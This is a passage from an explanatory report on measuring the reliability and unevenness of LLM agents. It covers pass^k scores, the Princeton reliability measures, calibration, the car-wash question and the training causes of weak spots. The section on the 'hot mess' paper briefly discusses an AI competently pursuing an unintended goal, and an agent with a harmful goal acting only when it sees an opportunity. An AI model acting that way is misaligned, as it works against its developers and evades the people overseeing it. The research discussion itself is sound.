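where "n choose k" is the number of different groups of k that one can pick from n. Three successes in five attempts, for example, allow ten possible pairs of attempts. Three pairs contain only successes and one contains only failures, so pass^2 is 0.3 and pass@2 is 0.9. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.6 would give 0.36 for pass^2. That shortcut is too high on average, because chance variation in the observed rate inflates its square.

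These estimates assume that the attempts are interchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that this is true only if earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged. For example, an agent that cancels a booking on its first run will find nothing to cancel on its second unless the experimenters restore the database.

Runs of the same task can differ even when the database is restored each time. In τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer and words its messages differently in each run. The benchmark's pass^k score therefore reflects both the tested model's inconsistency and its sensitivity to wording.

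Real agents usually fall between perfect consistency and an equal chance of success on every task. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a result for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which solved 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt and 25% on all eight attempts. An agent that always solved the same 61% of tasks would have scored 61% on both measures. An agent with a 61% chance of solving every task on each attempt would have solved only about 2% (0.61⁸) all eight times. GPT-4o's score lies between the two, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally.

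When k equals the number of attempts, pass^k is the share of tasks solved on every attempt, and pass@k is the share solved at least once. *DMAIC-Bench* (October 2026), a benchmark of multi-stage data analysis, gave agents three attempts at each task. On 48 tasks in one category, the model GLM-5.3-Flash had a pass^3 of 0.312 and a pass@3 of 0.542. It therefore solved 15 tasks every time, failed 22 every time and had mixed results on 11. On 18 tasks in another category, it scored zero on both measures because it consistently failed every task.

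*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the customer-service tests to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by the success rate on a single attempt. This gives the chance that an agent will solve a task on the next k − 1 attempts if it has just solved it. With k = 5, the ratio is 1 for the steady agent and 0.7⁴, or 0.24, for the wavering one. The ratio still depends partly on accuracy. A wavering agent with a success rate of 90% would get 0.66, although its failures are just as random.

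### The Princeton measures of reliability

Pass@k and pass^k record only success and failure. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton divided their four components of reliability into twelve measures. In *New Paper*, a post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that accuracy concerns how often failures occur and reliability concerns the nature of those failures.

| Component | Measure | How to calculate it (1 is best) |
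|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| | Choice of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often the agent uses each kind of action |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps one must edit to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the typical variation in cost, time and similar quantities, relative to their average |
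| Robustness | Faults, environment and wording (three measures) | Accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success has the higher confidence |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) |
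| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a broken rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, among tasks with one |

Rabanser and colleagues concede that engineers define reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. They argue that nobody can yet apply this definition to agents, because people may ask an agent for almost anything, its surroundings keep changing, and it is unclear what counts as a failure when an agent may reach a correct result by unsafe means. They offer their measures as a first step.

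The group tested agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and people typically answer over 90% of them correctly. The group used 165 of these questions. It used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found mistakes in the rest. Some had wrong answer keys, which make a confident and correct agent look overconfident.

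The version of the study that appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with release dates from March 2024 to May 2026. Each agent went through the same steps:

- It attempted every task five times. The group set the temperature to zero where a model allowed it, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding. They warn that agents running at higher temperatures may be less reliable than their results suggest.
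- It received five rewordings of each task, which GPT-4o had written in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations.
- It worked with tools that had a 20% chance of a simulated fault on each call, such as a timeout or a server error.
- It worked with data in altered formats, such as new field names and different ways of writing dates.
- After finishing a task, it rated its confidence in the result from 0 to 100.

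Consistency of actions needs two measures, one for which actions an agent chooses and one for their order. Suppose an agent searches, reads and then writes on one run, and reads, searches and then writes on the next. It used the same actions equally often, so it scores 1 for choice of actions. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of three steps, so it scores 0.33 for order. This difference would matter to an auditor who has to approve the procedure, but probably not to a customer who wants a refund. Rabanser and colleagues accept that varied methods can be an advantage, and suggest leaving both measures out of the total in those cases.

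The robustness measures are easier to interpret, but they can miss large changes in which tasks an agent solves. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when users reword their requests scores 0.75. But if rewording makes the agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, it scores 1 because its overall accuracy hasn't changed. The reworded tasks also have to be as hard as the originals. In one published sample, the original question asks about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but the reworded version names both France and Paris, which saves the agent two steps.

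The fault test is easier than the 20% figure suggests. In the published pseudocode, the testing program retries up to three times after a fault, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases, so the agent encounters a fault on only about 2% of its calls. This may be one reason most models score close to the maximum.

To measure safety, GPT-4o reads a record of each run and judges whether the agent broke any rules on a list, such as a requirement to check a customer's identity. Violations of low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The overall risk is the share of tasks with a violation multiplied by the average severity of those violations. An agent that commits medium-severity violations on 10% of tasks has a risk of 0.05, the same as one that commits high-severity violations on 5%. Rabanser and colleagues report safety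 separately because an average can hide rare disasters in this way. Their overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score.

The number of runs also limits what can be concluded from the safety scores. Running 26 tasks five times each gives 130 runs. An agent that commits no grave violation in 130 independent runs could still have a true violation rate as high as about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. By comparison, aviation regulators aim for one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours.

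### Testing the formula for outcome consistency

An earlier version of the Princeton study used a faulty formula for outcome consistency. It divided the variance of a task's results by p(1 − p) to stop accuracy from affecting the score. But the variance of a list of successes and failures is always p(1 − p), apart from a constant factor that depends on the number of runs. The two cancel, so every task with mixed results got the same value, whether the agent had succeeded once in five runs or four times. The score therefore depended only on how many tasks had mixed results.

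In the ICML version, Rabanser and colleagues instead divide the variance by 0.25, its largest possible value. Subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

| Successes in five runs | Earlier formula | Current formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | Same value for all mixed results | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | Same value for all mixed results | 0.04 |

The 30% to 75% range for outcome consistency in the group's blog post predates the correction, so it is not comparable with newer scores.

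The current formula distinguishes degrees of inconsistency, but with five runs it makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 70% chance of success on each run should score (2 × 0.7 − 1)² = 0.16. Over five runs it will average about 0.33, because luck will often produce four or five successes. An agent with a 50% chance, whose true score is zero, will average 0.2. If S is the average score over K runs, (K × S − 1)/(K − 1) removes this distortion. For the 70% agent, it gives (5 × 0.328 − 1)/4 = 0.16.

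Accuracy also affects the new score. If an agent has the same chance of success on every task, its true outcome consistency is 0 at an accuracy of 50% and 0.64 at 90%. An improvement in accuracy can therefore look like an improvement in consistency, even though the remaining failures are as random as before. Below 50%, higher accuracy lowers the score, so an agent that fails every task gets a perfect score and a lower one when it starts to solve a few.

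One remedy would be to compare the agent with a wavering agent of the same overall accuracy. If p is the accuracy on one task and P is the accuracy over all tasks, the measure would divide the average of p(1 − p) by P(1 − P) and subtract the result from 1. A steady agent would score 1 and a wavering agent 0 at any overall accuracy strictly between zero and 100%. The earlier formula was meant to achieve this, but the division has to use the accuracy over the whole benchmark because it cancels out on a single task. The measure would also need a correction for the small number of runs.

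*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) scores the similarity of an agent's outputs from 0 to 1, averages the scores over tasks, and tests the hypothesis that the true average is exactly 1. This is an odd hypothesis to test, since a single dissimilar pair of outputs disproves it. When exactly one task shows any inconsistency, the test statistic is −1, but the usual 5% standard requires a value below −1.64, so the test would fail to reject perfect consistency even though the evidence refutes it. If several tasks are equally inconsistent, it takes about three of them to cross the threshold.

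Their treatment of sequences of actions is more useful. Like the Princeton group, they separate changes in which actions an agent takes from changes in the order of those actions. They also add a version that gives more weight to differences near the end of a run. An agent may reasonably explore in different ways at the start, but if its runs still differ in the last few steps, it may not have settled on an answer.

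### Calibration and discrimination

An inconsistent agent is more useful if it can tell which of its results are wrong. Calibration and discrimination measure two parts of this ability, and an agent can have one without the other. Suppose two agents each solve seven tasks out of ten. The first gives a confidence of 70% every time, so it is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures. The second gives 98% on the seven tasks it solves and 92% on the three it fails, so it discriminates perfectly but is overconfident.

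| | Flat agent | Boastful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on its 7 successes | 70% | 98% |
| Confidence on its 3 failures | 70% | 92% |
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Calculating calibration involves sorting the results into ten groups by confidence, from 0–10% to 90–100%, and comparing each group's average confidence with its success rate. The flat agent's results all fall into one group, whose average confidence and success rate are both 70%, so its calibration is perfect. The boastful agent's results also fall into one group, with an average confidence of 96% and a success rate of 70%. The 26-point gap reduces the agent's calibration score to 0.74.

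Discrimination depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Seven successes and three failures make 21 pairs of one success and one failure. The boastful agent reports higher confidence for the success in every pair, so it scores 1. The flat agent's pairs are all ties, which by the usual convention count as half, so it scores 0.5, the same as random confidence would.

Most users would be better off with the boastful agent. Once they notice that results with confidence below 95% tend to be wrong, they can accept the rest and redo three tasks. The flat agent's confidence is well calibrated but doesn't help them choose which tasks to redo. The Brier score is meant to combine calibration and discrimination, but it puts the flat agent slightly ahead because it penalises each confident failure heavily. It is the only one of the three measures that counts towards the Princeton group's overall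 score, so a buyer should look at discrimination separately. It is also easier to fix poor calibration, by adjusting the confidence figures in light of past results, than to make an agent's confidence distinguish right answers from wrong ones when it doesn't already.

In the Princeton study, agents rated their confidence only after finishing a task. These ratings can help someone decide whether to trust a report, but they come too late to stop an agent from paying out a refund. The group chose this method because ordinary customers of the leading companies can use it. Other methods need access to a model's internal calculations, a large set of labeled examples, or a second model as a judge.

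### Wrong in the same way or in different ways

Two agents that fail equally often may fail in different ways. One may give the same wrong answer every time, while the other gives a different wrong answer on each attempt. Statisticians call this the difference between bias and variance.

Two bathroom scales illustrate it. For a person who weighs 60 kg, one scale always shows 62. Another shows 58 half the time and 62 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 4. The error of the scale that always shows 62 is all bias, since its average reading is 2 kg too high and its readings never vary. The other scale's average is exactly right, so its error is all variance, the scatter of readings around their own average. In general,

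average squared error = bias² + variance.

Repeated measurement reduces variance but not bias. For questions with two possible answers, a majority vote over five attempts would raise the wavering agent's accuracy from 70% to about 84%. The steady agent would stay at 70% regardless of the number of attempts.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used this split to study how capable AI systems are likely to fail. Many researchers worry that a very capable AI will competently pursue a goal its developers did not intend. Its errors would then go in a consistent direction and appear as bias. A very capable AI might instead be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal, in which case its errors would appear as variance. Co-author Sohl-Dickstein (2023) had argued in a blog post that animals, people, organisations and machines tend to become less coherent as they become smarter.

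Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, where the model makes the same mistakes every time, to 1, where its answers are right on average and all its error comes from variation between attempts.

The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of the open model Qwen3, all from 2025. The questions came from GPQA and from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The models also fixed faults in real software on SWE-bench, a benchmark that checks each repair with automatic tests. They answered questions about AI safety too, such as how they would react to being switched off. For GPQA and MMLU, the researchers changed the worked examples before each question from one attempt to the next, so the variance on those two tests includes some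 sensitivity to the prompt.

Their clearest result is that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models wrote out longer reasoning before answering. Such questions are also harder, which could explain the pattern, so Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, split at the median length. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. The same was true of SWE-bench attempts with more actions.

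This does not show that long reasoning causes scattered answers. A model that starts down an unpromising path may both write more and reach an unusual answer. When the researchers instead gave the models a larger budget for reasoning, accuracy rose, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Asking a model to think longer therefore does not seem to make its answers more scattered, but an attempt that runs unusually long for its question is a reason to be suspicious of its answer.

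The results for model size were mixed. Among the Qwen3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on easy MMLU questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. In an artificial test, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error.

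The researchers also tested how much averaging helps. They collected 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged the probabilities it assigned to the options, in groups of up to 32 answers. Variance was inversely proportional to group size and bias stayed the same, as the theory predicts. But averaging requires several attempts from the same starting point, and an agent cannot return to that point after deleting a file.

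Hägele and colleagues therefore predict that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will often resemble industrial accidents, and that consistent pursuit of a wrong goal is less likely. They conclude that research on badly specified goals becomes relatively more important.

### Objections to the hot mess result

The forecast drew sharp criticism on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. RobertM (2026) objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the paper gave "incoherence" a narrow technical meaning and then relied on the word's ordinary meaning. A reader naturally takes an incoherent AI to be one that cannot carry out a plan. A commenter on the post hoped that the paper would not change what "incoherence" means in the wider field. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence".

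A commenter also asked how agents could be growing less coherent while developers were competing to keep them coherent over longer tasks. Both are possible under the technical definition, because a model may fail far less often than its predecessor while a larger share of its failures is random.

Error-incoherence can rise because a model improves. If an agent's code sometimes passes a certain test and sometimes fails, with probability p of passing, its average squared error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). The share of error due to variance is p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p, so the agent's error-incoherence on such tests equals its accuracy. If its success rate rose from 50% to 90%, its variance would fall from 0.25 to 0.09, but its error-incoherence would rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

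*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments cannot support conclusions about the particular models tested, because a plausible hypothesis unrelated to those models also fits the results. The arithmetic above suggests one such explanation for the findings on size, since larger models got more of the hard questions right, which by itself could raise the share of variance. Accuracy does not explain the findings on length. Models were less accurate on questions with long reasoning, which should have lowered the share, and their accuracy hardly differed between short and long attempts at the same question. For these models, the link between length and scattered errors therefore looks fairly solid, but the link with size does not.

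The step from errors to goals is weaker than either. A model that always picks the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has probably learned something false, and it need not have a hidden aim. Conversely, an agent with a stable, harmful goal might pursue it in different ways on different occasions, or act only when it saw an opportunity, so its results could vary widely. RobertM argues that the experiments would not have justified conclusions about future alignment even if they had found the opposite, and this seems right. Hägele and colleagues think that their tasks involved no serious mismatch between what the models were trained for and what people wanted. They expect that where such a mismatch exists, it will cause most of the error once models are capable enough to avoid other mistakes.

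A single figure for variance may be too coarse even to describe ordinary failures. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the observation about long reasoning but argues that the measure combines at least three mechanisms with different causes and remedies. For example, an agent that loses track of its instructions halfway through a task could have the same error-incoherence as one that hesitates between two plausible answers. Voting over several attempts might help the second agent, but the first would probably gain more from a reminder of its instructions.

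## Why language models are uneven

Whether a weakness lasts depends on its cause. Some weaknesses come from the examples a model imitated in training. Others come from limits on what developers can score or let a model practise, or from the way a model takes in and retains information.

### Learning by imitation

Nobody knows exactly what data a commercial chatbot was trained on, so it is hard to trace a failure to its source. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, avoided this problem by training a small language model from scratch on a single game. In the 15 puzzle, a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty square until the numbers are in order. Bhatia wrote each starting board as 16 tokens and each move as the number of the tile that slides, with a final token to mark a finished puzzle. A conventional program, the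 "teacher", then solved a million random boards. The model learned to predict the next token in these solutions, as a chatbot learns to predict the next word.

The trained model solved 2,998 out of 3,000 new boards, and on 2,996 it made exactly the moves the teacher would have made. It cannot have memorised the answers, because there are more than ten trillion possible boards. Yet when Bhatia gave it a board that was one move from the solution, it made a few pointless moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved. It assigned a probability of over 97% to the first wrong move it made each time, so its confidence did not reveal the errors.

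Random boards are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards will probably include none. The model's training still included the last move a million times, because every solution passes through a board one move from the end, but no training example started from such a board. The model seems to have learned how to continue a typical solution, but not the simpler rule of stopping when the tiles are in order.

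If missing examples are the cause, adding easy boards to the training data should fix the problem. Weaknesses of this kind are probably easy to fix once somebody notices them, but a 99.9% success rate did not reveal this one. More data should reduce failures in common situations first, leaving failures in increasingly rare ones. Some situations that are rare in the data may look very easy to people, who seldom write down what everybody knows.

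Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since 1998 that neural networks cope well with cases like those in their training data and badly with others, a position he restated in Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* Brodsky's earlier *How smart is machine intelligence?* describes models that gave good directions through New York but failed when they had to take detours. Bhatia's experiment fits Marcus's view well, but it involved one small model that only imitated, whereas chatbots learn from far more varied text and then go through further training. The experiment shows that near-perfect performance can rest on a shortcut, but it doesn't establish whether a chatbot's performance does.

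### The car-wash question

The best-known suspected shortcut in commercial models emerged in February 2026, when people began telling chatbots that they wanted to wash their car and asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* describes a test by the software company Opper in which 42 models said to walk. When Opper asked each model ten more times, five always said to drive, 33 never did and 15 gave mixed answers. Nearly all the wrong answers relied on the short distance, the fuel saved and the benefit to the environment.

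A model could give the correct answer for reasons unrelated to the car. Perplexity's Sonar at first correctly recommended driving, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing food causes pollution. In all ten later runs, it repeated this argument but concluded that the user should walk.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly the distance and the goal each affect the answer. They used seven open-weight models, whose probabilities researchers can read directly, and computed

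s = log(probability of "walk" / probability of "drive").

A score of zero means that "walk" and "drive" are equally likely, a score of 2.2 means that "walk" is nine times as likely, and a score of 13.8 means that it is about a million times as likely. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the models gave "walk" the higher probability, with average scores from 2.2 to 13.8.

The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where nobody needs to bring a car. A model that applied the rule "the car must be there" would favour driving to the car wash at every distance. Instead, the car wash scores fell with distance much as the coffee scores did, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97. The need to bring the car lowered the scores by a roughly constant amount, from 2.0 to 10.1 depending on the model. In the six failing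 models, this was too little to outweigh the effect of a short distance, and they switched to driving only once the distance reached somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving at every distance, but its scores fell in the same way. Its preference for walking was weak to begin with, scoring 0.9 for coffee 10 metres away. Subtracting about 2.5 for the car gives −1.6, which makes driving five times as likely as walking. In Opper's test, where models had to give reasons as well as a choice, it chose driving in only one of ten runs.

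Li and colleagues also tried to express the imbalance as a single ratio by changing either the distance or the goal in the question. Changing the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much effect as changing the goal when the new words contradicted the old ones, but only 1.2 to 19 times as much when the new words were neutral. They therefore conclude from the ratio only that distance counted for more, and rely on the curves for any further conclusions.

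One would expect imitation to produce this kind of habit, since people who write about short trips usually recommend walking. But nobody has traced the habit to particular training texts, and Li and colleagues claim only to describe how the models behave.

### Whether the models know better

A model that gives the wrong answer may still have the relevant knowledge. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added irrelevant numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided being misled 54.8% of the time. The researchers selected requests that had already made a model fail, so this result does not measure how often such failures occur in everyday use. Models did worse on the test when requests contained more irrelevant numbers.

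Wu and colleagues then went back to cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but carried out the request anyway. When asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task, each model gave a sound answer in more than 90% of these cases. The researchers conclude that the models have the necessary common sense and that the task suppresses it. The evidence for this is limited, because the follow-up covered only cases in which the models had already shown some awareness of the problem. For Claude Opus 4.6, such cases made up 13% of all requests. In another 41%, it carried out the request without any sign of noticing the problem, and the researchers did not ask the follow-up question in those cases.

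Experiments with instructions also suggest that models often have the knowledge they need even when they answer wrongly. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times and never got the right answer. When Jo told the model to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering, it was right 17 times. In a follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4.6, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the model was right 100 times out of 100 when given the same instruction on its own, but at most 30% of the time when the instruction was inside the long prompts of a working product.

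Such instructions may also teach a model to answer "drive" whether or not the car is needed. Li and colleagues checked for this with 100 pairs of questions that differed by only a few words, with an unstated requirement that applied in only one version. For example, someone who is going to the car wash to buy a gift card can leave the car at home. All ten models acted on requirements that did not apply, in 12% to 39% of cases, compared with 10% for people. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real requirement but acted on one that did not apply in 18% of cases. The researchers tried three kinds of instruction on four models. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly helped the model tell the two versions apart, and the improvement was small.

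The newest models in Opper's polls answer the original question correctly. In *I Want to Wash My Car*, Opper's poll of 35 models, 22 said to walk and 12 said to drive. In a smaller Opper poll of newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3 all said to drive. Each model answered only once, and the poll did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. A single answer is weak evidence, since GPT-5.5 said to drive in the 35-model poll and to walk in another Opper poll. Claude Fable 5 also said to walk in an Opper poll that ended in a tie.

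The question is also famous by now. In the 35-model poll, Perplexity's Sonar Pro identified it as the "car wash test" from web pages it had found. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, thinks that models have simply learned the answer, according to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*. An earlier forum post, *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, predicted that developers might fix the particular failures it described, and said that such fixes would not be evidence of general ability.

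Less famous versions of the question are therefore more informative. Li and colleagues asked models available in July 2026 whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car. On average, the models said to drive only 46% of the time. Developers have since released stronger models, but the result suggests that training can correct the answer to one well-known question while leaving the underlying error largely uncorrected.

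### Tasks that software can score

After learning by imitation, a model goes through reinforcement learning. It attempts a task many times, something scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the network to make the successful ones more likely. The model can then discover methods that were not in the examples it imitated. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Karpathy argues that reinforcement learning works best where results are easy to verify. A computer can run tests on code, but consulting and most writing have no comparable measure.

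Automatic checking matters partly because it can be repeated across a huge number of attempts and is hard to fool. A human judge who made random mistakes would slow training but would still, on average, reward good work more than bad. Systematic mistakes do more damage, because if a judge tended to prefer long and confident reports, the model would learn to write them whether or not they were right.

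Developers extended this method to mathematics by using Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians can write proofs precisely enough for software to check. Lean let developers test whether an argument is valid much as they would test software. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, credits this step with much of AI's recent progress in mathematics. Four years earlier, language models had struggled with basic arithmetic.

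Lee sees the most progress over the past year in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity. These fields fit Karpathy's explanation, but developers also had commercial reasons to concentrate on code. Neither writer cites an experiment that separates the two causes.

Models can be weak at tasks that are easy to check. Software can check a completed Sudoku grid instantly, yet three leading models from 2025 scored zero on a collection of very hard Sudokus, according to TechRadar's *What Sudoku reveals about the limits of LLMs*. The answer to the car-wash question is just as easy to check. Developers seem to be able to remove weaknesses in this way only on checkable tasks, and to choose among those weaknesses according to their priorities.

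If this explanation is right, weaknesses in checkable tasks should disappear quickly once a developer works on them, while those in taste and judgment should last until someone finds a dependable way to score them. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was rumoured to have a "universal verifier" that could provide such scores in every field, but no product had appeared when The Decoder's article came out.

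### Practice that differs from the real task

Some tasks are easy to score but hard to practise. For instance, a computer can record whether a customer signed a contract, but a model learning to sell needs customers who react as real ones would. Lee compares this difficulty to the "sim-to-real gap" in robotics, the loss of skill when a robot moves from a simulation to the physical world.

The gap between simulation and reality is small for walking. The robotics company Figure collected what it called years of simulated practice in a few hours, and its real robot then walked without any adjustments. Brian Machado, who runs another robotics company, says walking is easier to simulate because "the floor doesn't do anything". Hammering a nail is much harder to simulate because the program has to reproduce all the forces and friction between hand and hammer. If it gets them slightly wrong, the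 robot can learn a technique that works only in the simulation.

Lee argues that programming and mathematics resemble walking, because their rules are exact and the same in training as in use. So do games such as Go and chess, which DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing millions of games against itself. Most office work is more like hammering, since it involves other people and a changing world that nobody can simulate accurately.

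Companies can still teach models such work by paying people to demonstrate it, or by deploying an imperfect system and learning from its mistakes. Both are much slower and more expensive than simulation. Lee therefore expects AI to improve more slowly at most office work than at code, and doubts that it will massively disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028. Even if the argument is right, these weaknesses may not be permanent, because it concerns only speed and cost.

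The size of the gap is harder to judge for office work. Lee points out that AI has had a surprisingly modest effect outside the few fields where it has advanced most, but lack of skill is only one possible reason. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Mollick gives the example of drug development. Even if AI finds promising drugs much faster, companies still have to recruit patients for trials, and regulators still have to review the results.

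Language models can also play other people, as they do with the customers in τ-bench. Practice with these simulated people might narrow the gap considerably, or it might produce an agent that handles language models well and people poorly. Lee's comparison explains why this matters, but we can't tell from it which outcome is more likely.

### Seeing and remembering

Language models also receive text and images differently from people. A model receives a word as one or more tokens, so it does not receive the letters directly. It also receives images as numbers, and details that are obvious to a person may be hard to recover from those numbers.

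A test with a real car in September 2026 shows how much this can matter. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler gave models control of the steering, accelerator and brakes of a Toyota Corolla on a short course marked with cones. Each model had up to three attempts in one continuous chat. GPT-6 Astra got 49% of the way round on its first attempt and finished on its second, which took more than five minutes. Claude Fable 5.1 got 9%, 10% and 45% of the way round on its three attempts. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii au lăsat GPT-6 Astra, Grok și Claude să conducă o mașină*, the researchers said the main difficulty was perception, especially locating the lane between the cones. These were general models without special training for driving, and a single course cannot show how well they would drive elsewhere.

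Weaknesses in perception will probably shrink with more training, because developers can generate any number of images whose contents they already know. Tools can also help. For example, a model that cannot see the letters in a word can count them by running a line of code.

Memory may be a harder problem to fix. Both models did better on their last attempt than on their first, perhaps because the chat still contained a record of the earlier runs. A new chat would normally start without that record, and the network had not changed. Danilevsky explains in IBM's article that a single correction can be outweighed by the millions of other pieces of data in a model's training, and that a lasting change requires another round of training. Developers cannot easily retrain a model for every mistake while millions of people are using it.

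Mollick considers this inability to learn anything permanently a major source of unevenness. The inability is consistent with the score of zero that Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 for long-term memory storage. More training before release can teach a model about offices in general, but not what a particular office decided last week. Notes and searchable records can only partly make up for this. If Mollick is right, tasks that depend on months of experience in one workplace should remain a weakness until developers change how models learn.

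That change could come suddenly. Mollick borrows the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for a single problem that holds back a whole system, and expects AI companies to concentrate on such problems. For example, models could summarise a book well but made dull slides, because they had to build the slides with code. Once Google's image generator could produce legible text, Google's software could draw each slide as a picture. Memory might improve in the same way, though Mollick warns that it may be harder to fix than researchers expect.

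### Ambiguous questions and missing tools

Some apparent weaknesses may have little to do with any of these causes. Danilevsky argues that viral puzzles are often deliberately unclear about what the user wants, so a strange answer reflects the question as much as the model. The car-wash question is harder for people than its fame suggests. When Rapidata put it to 10,000 people for Opper, with the same two options, 28.5% said to walk. Some may have been careless, and others may have imagined a different errand.

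But ambiguity cannot explain all the failures. Li and colleagues kept a question in their paired test only if at least four of five human raters agreed on the best action. The models still chose the right action only 73% of the time when an object had to be present, as in the car-wash question, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement, such as the shop having to offer a service.

Chris Hay, another IBM scientist, blames small models and chatbots with their "thinking" mode switched off. Opper's 35-model poll supports him in one case: the answer from Grok 4.20 was to drive in the version with reasoning and to walk in the version without it. But Kimi K2 Thinking was right in only two of Opper's ten runs. Li and colleagues also found that telling four models to think step by step made almost no difference in the paired test. Extra reasoning appears to help some models with this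 question, but it isn't a general fix.

The case that models fail for lack of tools is stronger. Models that fail at Sudoku when working only in text may solve it by writing and running a short program. The head of the AI company Pathway, who wrote the TechRadar article, dismisses this as a workaround because the program does the reasoning, and points out that the method works only when someone can state the rules exactly.

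Sometimes a model falls short only because it lacks access to information. Mollick describes a system based on GPT-4.1 that reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews, which are detailed summaries of medical research, in two days. The researchers who built it estimated that the same work would have taken people about 12 work-years. The system was more accurate than the human reviewers, but it could not open supplementary files or email scientists to ask for unpublished data. An email account and permission to use it might remove much of that weakness without any improvement in the model. More access would not help with the car-wash question, because the model already has all the information it needs.

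## Whether the gap between strong and weak tasks is narrowing

A language model can improve at every task and still become more uneven. Suppose a model scores −1 on one task and 0 on another, relative to people and in the units of the jaggedness index, and its successor scores 0 and +2. Both scores went up, and the successor is at least as good as the average person at both tasks, but the gap between the scores doubled from 1 to 2.

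Someone who claims that unevenness is shrinking could therefore mean that the floor is rising, that the spread is falling, or that fewer tasks remain on which people outdo the model. In the example, the floor rises and no task remains below human level, yet the spread grows. Other changes produce other combinations:

| Scores before | Scores after | Floor | Spread (highest minus lowest) | Tasks below human level |
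|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 0 | 0, +2 | Rises from −1 to 0 | Doubles from 1 to 2 | Falls from 1 to 0 |
| −3, −1 | −1.5, −0.5 | Rises from −3 to −1.5 | Halves from 2 to 1 | Stays at 2 |
| −2, −1, +1 | −2, +1, +1 | Stays at −2 | Stays at 3 | Falls from 2 to 1 |

An employer who wants to hand a whole job to a model needs to know which of the job's tasks the model still does worse than a human. Someone worried about a model's worst mistakes needs to know how it performs on its weakest tasks. The gap between strong and weak tasks matters most to people who judge a model by its best results, because a wide gap makes those results a poor guide to its performance on other tasks.

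### The floor has mostly risen

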